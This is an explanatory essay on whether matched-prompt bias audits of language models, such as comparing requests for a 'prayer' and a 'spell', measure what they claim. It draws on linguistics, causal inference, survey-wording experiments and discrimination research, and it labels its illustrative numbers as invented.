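# Construct validity when matched prompts differ in cultural connotation

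## What is a matched-prompt audit, and what changes when one word is swapped?

A matched-prompt audit compares a language model's answers to prompts written to differ in only one respect. The auditor takes a prompt, changes one word in a copy, and sends both versions to the model many times. If the answers differ, the auditor attributes the difference to the changed word, and usually to whatever that word stands for, such as a religion or a political party.

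The method doesn't require access to the model's internals. It also doesn't require an answer key, because the outputs from the two prompts are compared with each other. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, already used a version of this method. The researchers started with the prompt "Christians are", replaced "Christians" with atheists and followers of other religions, and collected 800 completions for each prompt. Words such as "violent" and "terrorist" appeared at a higher rate with Islam than with the other religions.

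AI companies still use similar designs. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it aims for its model to treat opposing political views with equal depth and quality, and it tests this with paired prompts from opposing sides. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* illustrates the idea with two requests, one to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, "strengthens" healthcare and the other to argue that it "weakens" healthcare. Anthropic also conceded, as Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) noted, that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", so people can still disagree about what the test's score measures.

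In one matched pair, the first prompt is "My friend has surgery tomorrow. Write a short prayer for her," and the second replaces "prayer" with "spell." The audit measures the caveat rate, the share of answers that add an unrequested warning or disclaimer, such as a reminder that the text is no substitute for medical care.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model adds a caveat to 4 of 100 prayers and 31 of 100 spells. The gap is 27 percentage points with a standard error of about 5, so chance is a poor explanation. The auditor can conclude that the model responds differently to these two strings of text, but not that it treats pagans worse than Christians. Drawing another ten thousand answers to the same two strings would make the estimate of the gap more precise without identifying which property of "spell" produced it.

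### Where the method comes from

Linguists have long worked with minimal pairs, which are two texts that are identical except for one word or short phrase. To find out whether a model has learned subject-verb agreement, a linguist compares the probability it gives to "The moon emerges" with the probability it gives to "The moon emerge". Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, set out why this can work. They treat the probability of a string s as depending on two hidden things: the message m that someone wanted to convey, and whether it came out grammatically (g = 1) or not (g = 0). Summing over the possibilities gives

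P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

When two sentences carry the same message, but one is correct and the other has a single error, their probabilities share the factor P(m), the probability that someone would express that message. This factor cancels when the linguist divides the correct sentence's probability by the other's, so the ratio reflects only the error. In the simple error model that Hu and colleagues adopt, where a slip has a small probability ε and can take any of K forms, the ratio is roughly K/ε whatever the sentence is about.

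The cancelling fails when the two messages differ in probability. Hu and colleagues give the pair "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". Only the first is grammatical, but messages about some man are far more common than messages about a Cordelia, so a model could assign the second a higher probability even if it has learned the grammar. Similarly, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigned a lower probability to the correct "The moons emerge" than to the incorrect "The moon emerge", presumably because English speakers usually talk about only one moon.

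An auditor's pair reverses this logic. Both requests about the friend's surgery are grammatical, and the auditor deliberately changes the message. Comparing them mostly cancels the effect of the shared wording, but the difference still includes everything that comes with the word "spell". Hu and colleagues note that strings with different words "will convey at least slightly different messages". A linguist can reduce this nuisance by choosing closer sentences, but an auditor can't eliminate it, because the audit depends on a difference in message.

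Matched-prompt audits also derive from paired-application studies. Researchers who study discrimination send employers applications with equivalent qualifications under different names, then compare how often each name gets a reply. Auditors adopted the same reasoning, and their method has the same weakness, which is that a name can signal class or age as well as ethnicity.

### What changes between "prayer" and "spell"

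Swapping one word for the other changes at least eight things at once: the practice referred to, the connotation, the register, how common the word is, the number of tokens, the text that usually surrounds the word, the word's other meanings, and perhaps the real risk in answering. An auditor can check most of these before sending any prompts.

The auditor normally cares about the difference in practice. Dictionary.com's entry for *prayer* begins with "a devout petition to God or an object of worship", while a spell is a formula that supposedly brings about its effect by magic. The two arguably differ in claimed efficacy as well as tradition, since a petition can go unanswered but a spell is supposed to work. A model that attaches a medical disclaimer to spells may therefore be reacting to the claim of efficacy rather than the tradition. Auditors can find out how readers interpret the two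 requests by showing them both and asking what the writer wants and whether she expects the prayer or spell to help.

Connotation covers the attitudes and associations a word carries beyond what it refers to. Psychologists have rated large vocabularies for pleasantness, so an auditor can look words up. The norms used in *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* put "joy" at 8.21 and "greed" at 2.48. Such ratings matter even when every word comes from the same religion. *The Influence of Divine Rewards and Punishments on Religious Prosociality* discusses experiments that expose people to religious words and then measure their generosity, and points out that "hell" may frighten people and "heaven" may cheer them up. In one experiment it describes, reward words, whether secular ("applause") or religious ("heaven"), raised generosity more than neutral words, whether secular ("tree")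 or religious ("temple"). A researcher who had compared only "heaven" with "tree" would have attributed the effect to religion rather than reward.

Experimenters can screen for this beforehand. For *How prosocial behaviors are maintained in China*, researchers had thirty people rate forty Buddhist words, forty words for communist authority and forty neutral words, and kept twenty of each. On a seven-point scale of relatedness to Buddhism, the chosen Buddhist words scored 5.77 and the neutral ones 1.65. The sets did not differ significantly in how exciting people found them. Thirty raters could easily miss a modest difference, but this is still a much stronger check than choosing two words without any ratings.

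Register is the variety of language a word belongs to, such as liturgical, scholarly, commercial or colloquial. Word counts by genre are a usable measure of it. wordfrequency.info provides them for the Corpus of Contemporary American English, which has a billion words in eight genres, from blogs and TV scripts to academic prose. For British English, the *Frequency lists* from Lancaster University's UCREL research centre separate imaginative from informative writing. "Agreement" occurs 211 times per million words in informative writing and 25 times in imaginative writing, while "air" is more common in imaginative writing, at 305 times per million against 177. "Spell" in the magical sense is probably more common in fiction, and the same kind of list can test this guess.

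Word frequency is how often a word occurs in a body of text. WordDisk's *Word Frequencies* explains the usual logarithmic scale, the Zipf scale, which is the base-10 logarithm of a word's occurrences per billion words, so a word at 6 appears once in every thousand words. The University of Sheffield's *tarot* page lists "tarot" at about 1.04 per million in any sense, or roughly 3 on the Zipf scale, but it names no corpus, so the figure is hard to compare with a count of "rosary" from another source. Both words in a pair need counts from the same corpus, because frequencies can vary widely even within a single topic. *Can you feel meaning?*, a study of how people experience spiritual concepts, used thirty words relevant to spiritual belief, and their counts in its database of British subtitles ranged from 7 to 30,204. How evenly a word is spread across texts also matters. The dispersion score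 at wordfrequency.info is close to 1 for a word like "the", which is everywhere, and close to 0 for a specialised word concentrated in a few texts.

Tokens are the pieces a model's software cuts text into before processing it. Common words are often a single token, rarer words are often split into several, and the splits vary by model. Token count is the easiest item to check, since the auditor only has to run the tokenizer on both prompts and compare the totals.

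The words that usually surround each term are harder to match. Merriam-Webster's *Words to Describe prayer*, compiled from published text, includes prayer beads, books, rugs, meetings and vigils. "Spell" appears with wizards, and in game manuals with damage points and casting times. Linguists measure this by counting a word's neighbours and calculating how much more often they appear together than chance would predict. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* checked its own materials this way. For each noun, it looked at the hundred most frequent strongly associated verbs within four words to the left, and confirmed that none of the verbs in its experiment was among them.

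Studies of training data show which words occur near religious terms. *The Pile* (2021), which describes a large open collection of training text, reports that "radical" often occurs near "muslim" and "rational" near "atheist". "Religious" also often occurs near "atheist", probably because atheists come up in conversations about religion, since the word hardly describes them. The tables in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), on a later collection of web text, list "singles" at 0.110 for "jewish" and 0.002 for "atheist", apparently because the collection includes text from dating sites. If a model turned to matchmaking whenever a prompt contained "Jewish", few people would call that a view about Judaism. Vocabulary also affects which speakers models believe. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) put physics terms into the frames of some empty New Age sentences, and most of the models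 tested switched from crediting a spiritual leader to crediting a scientist.

Both words also have other senses. "Prayer" can mean the part of a legal petition that states what the petitioner wants, or a slim chance, as in "not having a prayer", which is a bad association in a prompt about surgery the next day. "Spell" is more ambiguous, because it is a verb about letters and, as a noun, can also mean a stretch of time, as in "a dizzy spell" or "a short spell in hospital". The example prompt asks for "a short spell" in a sentence about surgery. Most models will surely work out what the writer wants, but only one of the two prompts has this ambiguity. A raw frequency count for "spell" also mixes all the senses, so an auditor who wants only the magical sense has to read a sample of corpus lines and sort them by hand.

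Other pairs, such as "priest" and "witch", have the same problem. Both words name people who perform rites, but "priest" is an occupation with an employer, while "witch" is also an insult and a Halloween costume.

The last item is real risk. A rhyme about healing light seems about as harmless as a prayer, but spells often come with instructions, and some of those deserve a warning, such as leaving a candle burning or taking a herbal drink the night before an anaesthetic. If the model's spells contain such steps and its prayers don't, some of the extra caveats are good advice. An auditor could remove the caveats and ask a nurse which answers need a warning.

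Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023), in *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, raise the same problem with an existing test of "ethnic bias", in which a model fills in the missing country in a sentence saying that people from there are pirates. The test counts a model as biased to the extent that it predicts some countries over others, such as Somalia over Austria. But Austria is landlocked, and a model would have to ignore that fact to pass.

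This matters because small changes of wording sometimes change a model's answers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reports that asking for a metaphor "involving" time, rather than "about" time as in an earlier prompt, modestly raised the overall diversity of answers on the one topic tested. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026), suppressing a single "inert" prompt word changed a small model's final answer to 23% of the maths questions where researchers tried it.

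### Constructs and construct validity

A construct is a property that a tester wants to measure but cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or unequal treatment of religions. The auditor has to infer how unequally a model treats religions from something countable, here the caveat rate. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the test result as a measure of the construct.

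An audit can be repeatable without measuring what it is meant to measure. If the invented 27-point gap appeared every day for a year, the audit would be highly reliable, but it might still be measuring how models respond to the vocabulary of fantasy games. Favouritism towards established religion, caution about claims to heal, or confusion over what the writer wants could also produce the gap, and a single pair of prompts isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

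Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues use a narrower term, content validity, that fits the problem well. A test has content validity when the tester has spelled out the construct and the test measures its relevant aspects without picking up irrelevant ones. An auditor must therefore say what the audit is meant to measure, including what a good model would do. A model that added excessive disclaimers to answers about both prayers and spells could have equal caveat rates, so equal rates alone don't show that a model is good. The auditor must also check what else changed when the word was swapped.

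### Badly matched pairs were a known fault

Researchers had documented these problems before chat assistants were widely used. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined four benchmarks that use contrasting sentences to measure stereotypes. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs use material written by crowdworkers, and their scores depend on which version a model assigns a higher probability. WinoBias and Winogender test how a model resolves a pronoun. Four of the researchers listed pitfalls and then labelled samples of 100 tests from the datasets (for Winogender, all 120 templates). The title comes from a StereoSet item on race whose context sentence is about liking Norwegian salmon.

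| Benchmark | Tests free of every listed pitfall | Tests free of all but basic control faults |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, between sentences | 0% | 9% |
| StereoSet, within a sentence | 6% | 10% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, world knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| WinoBias, syntax | 38% | 48% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

In the second column of figures, typos, mismatched sentence lengths, pairs in which more than one item changed, and similar slips don't count against a test. These figures aren't much higher than those in the first column. Proofreading would have fixed few of these tests, because most of the problems came from the choice of what to compare.

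Several items on the list apply directly to prayers and spells. One is "uneven baselines", which occur when the swapped words differ greatly in what they normally appear with. The example is a sentence about a construction worker's wheelbarrow, or wheelchair, stuck in the gravel. If a model finds "wheelbarrow" likelier there, that reflects its knowledge of building sites and doesn't measure its associations with disability. Blodgett and colleagues also found pairs that contrast different kinds of groups. In CrowS-Pairs, the less stereotyped sentence replaced "poor" with "white" 18 times. They also describe a problem that can arise when someone tries to make a pair match more closely. Writers rarely name the group they take as the default, so "young straight man" reads oddly beside "young gay man" even though the phrases match word for word. An auditor who replaced the original pair with "Christian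 prayer" and "pagan prayer" might run into this problem, since many people who want a Christian prayer just ask for a prayer.

The percentages come from small samples and depend on the judgement of the people who wrote the list. The benchmarks also scored probabilities and pronouns, whereas a current audit would usually collect whole answers. But the faults are in the sentence pairs, so they remain when the same pairs are used to test a newer model.

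Two years later, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues published a much broader review of 77 papers, which contained 90 bias tests built on prompts or templates. (Blodgett co-wrote both studies, so they are not fully independent.) In 71% of the tests, the researchers gave no reason for the demographic terms they had chosen, and in 20% they did not even list the terms. In 22%, it was unclear how a good model should behave. In two thirds of the tests, the researchers wrote the prompts themselves or reused ones written for earlier papers, often with little explanation of why the prompts suited the new purpose.

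Some terms borrowed from earlier datasets were poorly matched. One paper used "Jihad" and "Holy Trinity" to represent religion in general, though their connotations differ greatly. Another reused "schoolgirl" as a gender term. The word was originally paired with "schoolboy", but it has pornographic associations that the male word lacks. Even "poet" and "poetess" aren't directly comparable, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out, because the feminine form may have connotations of its own or have dropped out of common use. They single out Bartl and Leavy for praise. Bartl and Leavy reused a set of test sentences from 2018 but left out "this girl" and "this boy", because people often call grown women girls and don't call grown men boys in the same way.

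## What would it mean for a word swap to isolate one variable?

An auditor can word most concepts in several ways. A request that draws on pagan practice might ask for a spell, a charm, a Wiccan blessing or a few lines to say over a candle. If the caveat rate is the same for all of these, "the effect of asking for something pagan" is one number. Otherwise, the phrase has no definite meaning until the auditor specifies the wording.

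Epidemiologists know this problem from medicine. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, use the example of an operation that several surgeons offer. A patient might do well under one surgeon and badly under another, so there is no single outcome "under surgery". They write Y_j(a, k) for the outcome that patient j would have if she received treatment a in version k. The trouble disappears if

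Y_j(a, k) = Y_j(a, k′)

for every patient, every treatment and every two versions of it. VanderWeele had named this condition treatment variation irrelevance in 2009. The versions may differ, as long as the differences don't affect the outcome under study. The condition can therefore hold for one outcome and fail for another. Swapping "charm" for "spell" might change how often a model adds a caveat but not how long its answers are.

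In an audit, a is the concept, k is the wording, and the outcome is whether the answer contains a caveat. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce a caveat on one run and none on the next. The appendix to VanderWeele's *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework* (2018) allows for this. It calls an intervention well defined if it gives each individual a unique outcome or, where chance plays a part, a unique distribution of outcomes. For a caveat, that distribution is a rate, r(a, k), and the condition becomes r(a, k) = r(a, k′). An auditor can test this by sending several wordings of one concept and comparing the rates.

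A word swap in a prompt seems unlikely to isolate one variable. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) argues that every such edit is a compound treatment, a concept from Hernán and VanderWeele for an intervention that changes several possible causes at once. Anyone can list which tokens changed, but vocabulary, grammar and word statistics change along with the attribute the auditor wanted to change. The paper concludes that such edits violate treatment variation irrelevance. That conclusion is slightly too general, because an extra difference does no harm if it doesn't affect the outcome. Still, nobody should assume that the extra differences are harmless for a word like "spell".

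Yang and colleagues list three approaches that the epidemiologists' work suggests. An auditor can narrow the intervention until the remaining wordings all produce the same effect, vary the wording and show that the effect stays stable, or settle for an average effect over wordings and work out what it means. Yang and colleagues use the third approach, with harmless paraphrases for comparison.

### What a word implies about everything else

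Some unwanted differences come from the reader's assumptions. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, examined this in studies where people read a short scenario and give an opinion. One such study tests how believing that a country is a democracy affects support for attacking it. The scenario describes a country that is about to build a nuclear bomb, and the researchers tell some readers that it is a democracy and others that it is not. But readers who are told it is a democracy may also picture a richer, more European country.

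Dafoe and colleagues write Z for the text that varies, D for the reader's belief about the attribute of interest, and B for her beliefs about the background. Information equivalence is the condition that

B_i(Z = 1) = B_i(Z = 0)

for every reader i. In other words, changing the text leaves the relevant background beliefs where they were. Without this, the difference between the two groups has no necessary relationship to the effect of D, even if the researchers assigned the texts at random.

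To find out how often the condition fails, they gave the nuclear scenario to 3,080 Americans and asked about ten background attributes of the country, including its region, wealth, religion and alliances. They asked about the country as it was ten years earlier, so that readers wouldn't take the attributes for consequences of democracy. In the basic version, the two groups' answers differed on all ten attributes. Asking readers to think of the scenario in the abstract didn't help. Stating the country's alliances and trade reduced the differences on those points and on closely related ones, but not on region or religion.

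In another version, which worked much better, an officer shoots the president of a fragile democracy. The democracy survives if the president lives; otherwise the army takes over. Because luck decides the outcome, readers can infer little about the country's past from its type of government. All the versions still led to the same broad conclusion, that people are less willing to attack a democracy. When information equivalence fails, a result needs more support, but it may still be right.

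In the surgery example, "spell" might suggest that the person asking is young, is writing a fantasy novel, or has a friend who distrusts doctors. The last would be a decent reason for a medical caveat. An auditor can ask the model or human readers to guess each of these things from each prompt, then check whether the guesses differ. For this test, it hardly matters whether a language model has beliefs in the way survey respondents do. The auditor could also add a sentence saying that the friend trusts her surgeon, which would address the assumption about distrust but probably leave the others.

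Adding detail can also create problems. Dafoe and colleagues point out that setting the nuclear scenario in the Middle East would make readers' guesses about religion differ more, because the negative correlation between democracy and having a Muslim majority is stronger there than in the world as a whole. Too many details also produce scenarios that readers find implausible, such as one in which a Western European democracy tries criminals under Sharia law. A prompt in which a parish priest needs a spell for the Sunday newsletter would be similarly implausible.

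### What the texts themselves contain

Even if both prompts led to exactly the same assumptions about the writer and her friend, "spell" would still differ from "prayer" in tone and register. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer treat this as a separate problem that comes before the one Dafoe and colleagues describe. They define a latent treatment as a property of a text that researchers can change only by changing the text, such as whether a campaign advertisement is negative. The text has other properties, some of which also affect readers.

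They write Z for the property of interest (1 if present, 0 if absent) and B for all the unmeasured properties that matter to the outcome. The effect they want is

Σ_b ( E[Y(Z = 1, B = b)] − E[Y(Z = 0, B = b)] ) · Pr(B = b)

This compares texts with and without the property of interest within each combination b of other properties, then averages the differences, weighted by how common each combination is. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) has a similar target, which it defines as changing the latent treatment while the text's other attributes stay fixed.

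A simple comparison of averages gives the right answer if Z and B are independent, or if B doesn't affect the outcome. Fong and Grimmer use invented turnout figures to show what happens otherwise. Negative advertisements lower turnout by 5 points when they aren't about policy and by 11 points when they are. Half of the advertisements are about policy, so the average effect is a drop of 8 points. But only a quarter of the negative advertisements are about policy, compared with two thirds of the others, and policy advertisements go with higher turnout. Comparing average turnout between the negative advertisements and the others therefore gives a drop of 10.7 points instead of 8.

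Randomly assigning the advertisements to voters doesn't remove the error, because it balances the voters but doesn't change the texts. An auditor who tests one model has even less to gain from random assignment, since the same model reads every prompt. Her position is also worse than in the turnout example because, with a single pair, every property that differs between the two texts is perfectly correlated with the concept. She can measure each property and still can't separate their effects. Fong and Grimmer call this aliasing. One of their real examples is a study that compared an ethnic appeal to voters with a text about recycling. Only the appeal encouraged people to vote and reminded them when the election was, so its effect could have come from either of those instead of ethnicity.

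Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles from two leading political science journals. Of the 29 that used survey experiments, 66% had a design in which another property of the text might explain the result, and 97% used only one text per condition. Using a single text is a problem even if the pair is perfectly matched, because the effect may depend on properties that both texts share. For example, a word swap might produce a large gap in medical caveats in a request about surgery but none in a request about an exam.

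### Two questions and four prompts

An audit can measure what happens when people type one word instead of the other, or what happens when the concept changes and the wording stays comparable. The first effect includes everything that comes with the word, such as its bad reputation, its rarity and its association with games. Those same features confound the second. Dafoe and colleagues similarly distinguish studies of how people react to information as presented, such as "welfare" versus "assistance to the poor", from studies of how a particular belief affects them. Only the second kind needs information equivalence.

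A user might ask a model for something to read to a friend before surgery in one of four ways. A request for a short Christian blessing expresses a religious concept in plain wording, and a request for a faith-healing invocation expresses one in charged wording. For an occult concept, the plain request is for a short Wiccan blessing and the charged one is for a witch's spell. The following rates at which a hypothetical model adds caveats are invented and unrelated to the invented rates given earlier for prayers and spells.

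| | Plain wording | Charged wording |
|---|---|---|
| Religious concept | 10% | 20% |
| Occult concept | 15% | 45% |

The usual audit sends only the Christian blessing and the witch's spell, and finds caveats in 10% of responses to the first and 45% of responses to the second. This answers the first question, at least for these two strings. Someone who asks this model for a witch's spell is 35 percentage points more likely to get a caveat than someone who asks for a Christian blessing.

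The auditor can't answer the second question from the same two numbers, because the answer depends on the other two prompts. If the Wiccan blessing had also got caveats 45% of the time and the faith-healing invocation 10%, the wording would have made no difference and the concept would account for the whole gap. If those two rates were swapped, the wording would account for all of it. The auditor would have seen 10% and 45% in both cases. An auditor who compared the faith-healing invocation with the Wiccan blessing instead would have found more caveats on the religious side, 20% against 15%.

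Even the first question gets harder if the auditor wants to draw conclusions about users in general. VanderWeele and Hernan show that researchers can estimate an average effect without knowing which version of a treatment each person received, but that average applies to the way versions are currently assigned. In their example, which compares surgery with radiation, a health service can't send every cancer patient to its best surgeon, so it needs to know how well surgery works with the surgeons it has. Similarly, the average in an audit depends on how people actually phrase their requests. If 90% of religious requests used plain wording and 70% of occult ones used charged wording (also invented), the overall rates would be 11% and 36%, a gap of 25 points. If everyone used each wording half the time, the gap for the same model would be 15 points.

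### Why the 35 points don't split in one way

An auditor might want to know how much of the 35-point gap comes from the concept and how much from the wording. She can change the Christian blessing into the witch's spell in two steps, one for the concept and one for the wording, in either order.

If she changes the concept first, the rate goes from 10% to 15%, and changing the wording then takes it to 45%, so the concept accounts for 5 points and the wording for 30. If she changes the wording first, the rate goes from 10% to 20%, and changing the concept then takes it to 45%, so the concept accounts for 25 points and the wording for 10. Both calculations are correct, and both add up to 35 points.

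They disagree because of an interaction, which means that the effect of one factor depends on the other. Charged wording adds 10 points to a religious request and 30 to an occult one. The difference between those effects is

(45 − 15) − (20 − 10) = 20

and the whole gap is 5 for the concept alone, 10 for the wording alone, and 20 that appear only when both change. Whichever factor the auditor changes second gets the 20. With no interaction, the order wouldn't matter and the split would be unique.

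A common compromise is to average over the possible orders, which economists call a Shapley decomposition. Here it gives the concept (5 + 25)/2 = 15 points and the wording (30 + 10)/2 = 20. *Metabolic syndrome and liver fibrosis in nondiabetic MASLD*, a medical study, uses such a decomposition to divide the effect of a diagnosis among its five component abnormalities. The diagnosis requires at least three of the five, and sixteen different combinations satisfy that rule, so "having the syndrome" is a compound exposure. The method treats the factors alike, but the 20 shared points still belong to neither factor alone. Reporting only the two averages hides these shared points, which are the most informative part of the table.

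The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose the witch's spell had received caveats 30% of the time instead of 45%. Charged wording would then add 10 percentage points to the religious rate and 15 to the occult rate, which is still an interaction. As a ratio there would be no interaction, because charged wording would double both rates. With the original figures there is an interaction on both scales, since charged wording doubles the religious rate and triples the occult one. An auditor should choose the scale before seeing the results.

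Changing "prayer" to "spell" changes eight things at once. If each were varied separately, there would be 256 combinations and 40,320 orders in which to make the eight changes. Many of the combinations would make no sense as English. Designs that vary several factors at once can handle a limited number of these differences, but the auditor has to decide which ones matter to her claim.

### Is the connotation part of the category?

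Some scholars of discrimination think it is a mistake to treat a concept and its connotation as separate, as this discussion has so far. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues this about race in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. Researchers usually define racial discrimination as the effect of changing someone's race while holding everything else constant. But if race is a social category and not a biological one, as most academics and judges say they believe, it consists of meanings that slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation built up over centuries. Without those meanings, only a physical marker would remain, with no more social significance than freckles, so an experiment that held everything else constant would no longer be about race.

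She compares this to isolating the effect of being Germany instead of Uruguay. A researcher would have to strip out history, institutions, language and culture to reach a pure "countriness" that doesn't exist. On her account, deciding whether an act is discriminatory takes an understanding of what the category means in a society and a moral theory of what is fair given that meaning, so a difference in outcomes can't settle the question.

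A familiar objection is that nobody can change a person's race. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, dealt with this by studying perceptions of a trait instead of the trait itself, since a researcher can change what a decision-maker perceives. Kohler-Hausmann answers with a different objection, that people don't perceive a neutral candidate and then add a race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) returned to the view of race as perception, and noted that researchers commonly equate its effect with "disparate treatment", a legal category, which gives the method considerable weight in court.

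The argument also applies well to magic. In *The Golden Bough*, the anthropologist James Frazer separated religion, which tries to win the favour of higher powers, from magic, which tries to compel results. The dictionary contrast between a petition and a formula is much the same. Randall Styers, in *Making Magic* (2004), argues that scholars who drew such distinctions were also prescribing what respectable modern religion should be, using magic as the example of what it should not be. Wouter Hanegraaff's *Esotericism and the Academy* (2012) traces how Protestant and Enlightenment writers gathered astrology, alchemy, magic and other subjects into a category of rejected knowledge. The main thing these subjects shared was that respectable scholars had rejected them.

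If that history is right, disrepute is part of what made these practices "occult". A medal of Saint Christopher and a talisman are both small objects worn for protection, and the choice of label reflects who approves of them. An auditor who looks for an occult word with no unfavourable connotation may end up with a word for something else. The "Wiccan blessing" in the table, for example, may be both less occult and more politely phrased than the witch's spell.

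Fong and Grimmer face a mild version of this problem. They advise researchers not to adjust for the tone of a negative advertisement, because the tone results from the advertisement being negative and is therefore part of the treatment. They also require that every combination of other properties occur both with and without the property of interest. If some feature can occur only with magic, an auditor has to either measure and adjust for it or include it in her definition of magic.

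Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, accept that race is a composite and propose to keep experimenting by studying its elements. One of their designs measures the effect of a racial cue, and the other stays within a group and varies an element that can change. In an audit, the equivalent of the first would be to send a prompt containing the ordinary word "spell". The equivalent of the second would be to keep the request about occult practice and vary how it describes that practice.

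Kohler-Hausmann objects that the components of a bundle don't keep their effects when someone changes the rest of it. She is right, and the 20-point interaction is a small example, since the effect of charged wording depends on the concept it describes. The experiment is still possible, but this limits what the auditor can say about each component. The four rates here are invented, but measured rates would be real properties of the model, and so would the finding that charged wording matters three times as much for the occult request, in percentage points. The auditor still couldn't call the 5 points "the true effect of the occult" and dismiss the other 30 as noise.

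She should also check that readers recognise the plain version. *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research* treats race as a constructed category but still aims to measure discrimination. In its model, people use observable traits both to interpret someone's racial category and to make decisions. It stresses the need to measure that interpretation, which it calls the racial "first stage". *The Confounder Trap* skips this stage by assuming that readers perceive what the researcher's label says, and it considers this reasonable when specific words define the treatment. The assumption is safer for the word "spell" than for the concept behind it. If most readers took the Wiccan blessing for an ordinary get-well message, its 15% wouldn't be a rate for occult requests.

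It makes sense to test both the ordinary word and the plainer wording, because the results matter to different people. Many modern witches call what they do spells, so the 45% is the relevant figure for them, even if the model treats them almost like Christians when they say "blessing". Someone who claims that the model disfavours occult beliefs regardless of phrasing needs the comparison between 10% and 15%.

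That comparison needs more data than the headline gap. With 100 answers to each prompt, the standard error on the 5-point difference is about 4.7 points, so the auditor couldn't distinguish it from zero. With 1,000 answers each, it falls to about 1.5. The interaction combines all four rates, so its standard error is larger, about 8 points with 100 answers per prompt and 2.5 with 1,000.

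## What have survey researchers learned from changing one word in a question?

Survey researchers have compared matched wordings since at least 1941. In a split ballot, they divide a sample at random, give each half a different version of a question, and compare the answers. Because the two groups are alike on average, a difference too large to be chance must come from the wording. Researchers have argued for decades about which aspect of the wording causes the difference for a few well-known word pairs.

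### "Forbid" and "allow"

Donald Rugg's 1941 experiment asked some Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. Logically, anyone who opposes allowing the speeches should support forbidding them, but far more people said no to "allow" than said yes to "forbid". Rugg thought that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more apparent, according to a quotation in Macmillan's textbook figure *It Depends How You Ask*. In figures Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published in 1981, 48% of Americans opposed allowing such speeches and only 21% supported forbidding them.

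If the two halves of the sample were alike, at least 27% of people would have refused to allow the speeches and also declined to forbid them. These two answers can be consistent. Suppose attitudes run from 0, for someone who wants the speeches stopped, to 10, for someone who wants them protected. Perhaps only people below 2 would say yes to forbidding the speeches, because that sounds drastic, and only people above 5 would say yes to allowing them, because that sounds like an endorsement. Everyone in between would say no to both questions.

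Alternatively, the two verbs may bring different attitudes to mind. Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, tried to distinguish these explanations with two experiments, one on environmental issues and one on ethnic groups. She looked at correlations instead of percentages because, if both verbs draw on the same attitude, the answers should rank people in much the same order even though the verbs produce different totals. A later paper, *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, concludes that people hold similar attitudes under both wordings but translate them differently into "yes" and "no", and that the two questions are equally valid.

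In this case, the questions ask about the same thing, but the wording changes what an answer means. This mostly affects audits that ask a model for a yes or no. An auditor who counts caveats in the model's responses avoids the problem, because the prompt doesn't give the model a set of answers to choose from.

### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults by the research organisation NORC, asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on each item in a list. Since 1984 it has given randomly chosen parts of its sample different names for the same items. Smith (2006), in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*, pooled 15 of these surveys, with about 29,300 respondents. The differences below are in the percentage who answered "too little", and a minus sign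 means that the percentage was lower with the standard wording.

| Standard wording | Alternative wording | Average difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Assistance to the poor | −43.7 |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | +26.3 |
| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | +10.2 |
| Improving the condition of blacks | Assistance to blacks | +7.0 |
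| The military, armaments, and defense | National defense | −0.7 |
| Foreign aid | Assistance to other countries | under 1 either way |

The welfare gap stayed between 38 and 47 points in all 15 surveys, and it was still large in 2018. Smith and Son (2019), in *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018*, subtract the percentage who say "too much" from the percentage who say "too little". The 2018 scores were +66.0 for assistance to the poor and −15.3 for welfare.

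Four of the alternative wordings use the word "assistance". Support was higher with one of them, lower with two, and practically unchanged with the fourth. An auditor who rated "assistance" for pleasantness would have learned little about any of these results, because each depends on the rest of the phrase and on the wording it replaced.

"Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" name slightly different things. The Shanker Institute's *Why Do Most Americans Support "Assistance To The Poor" But Oppose "Welfare"?* points out that the programme most people associate with "welfare", Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, is a tiny fraction of American social spending. Some respondents may correctly regard it as one kind of assistance among several, and they may have reasons to like it less than the others. Campbell and Gaddis (2017), in *I Don't Agree with Giving Cash*, found that Americans prefer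 in-kind benefits, such as food stamps, to cash transfers. Someone who wants more food aid and less cash aid can consistently answer "too little" for "assistance to the poor" and "too much" for "welfare".

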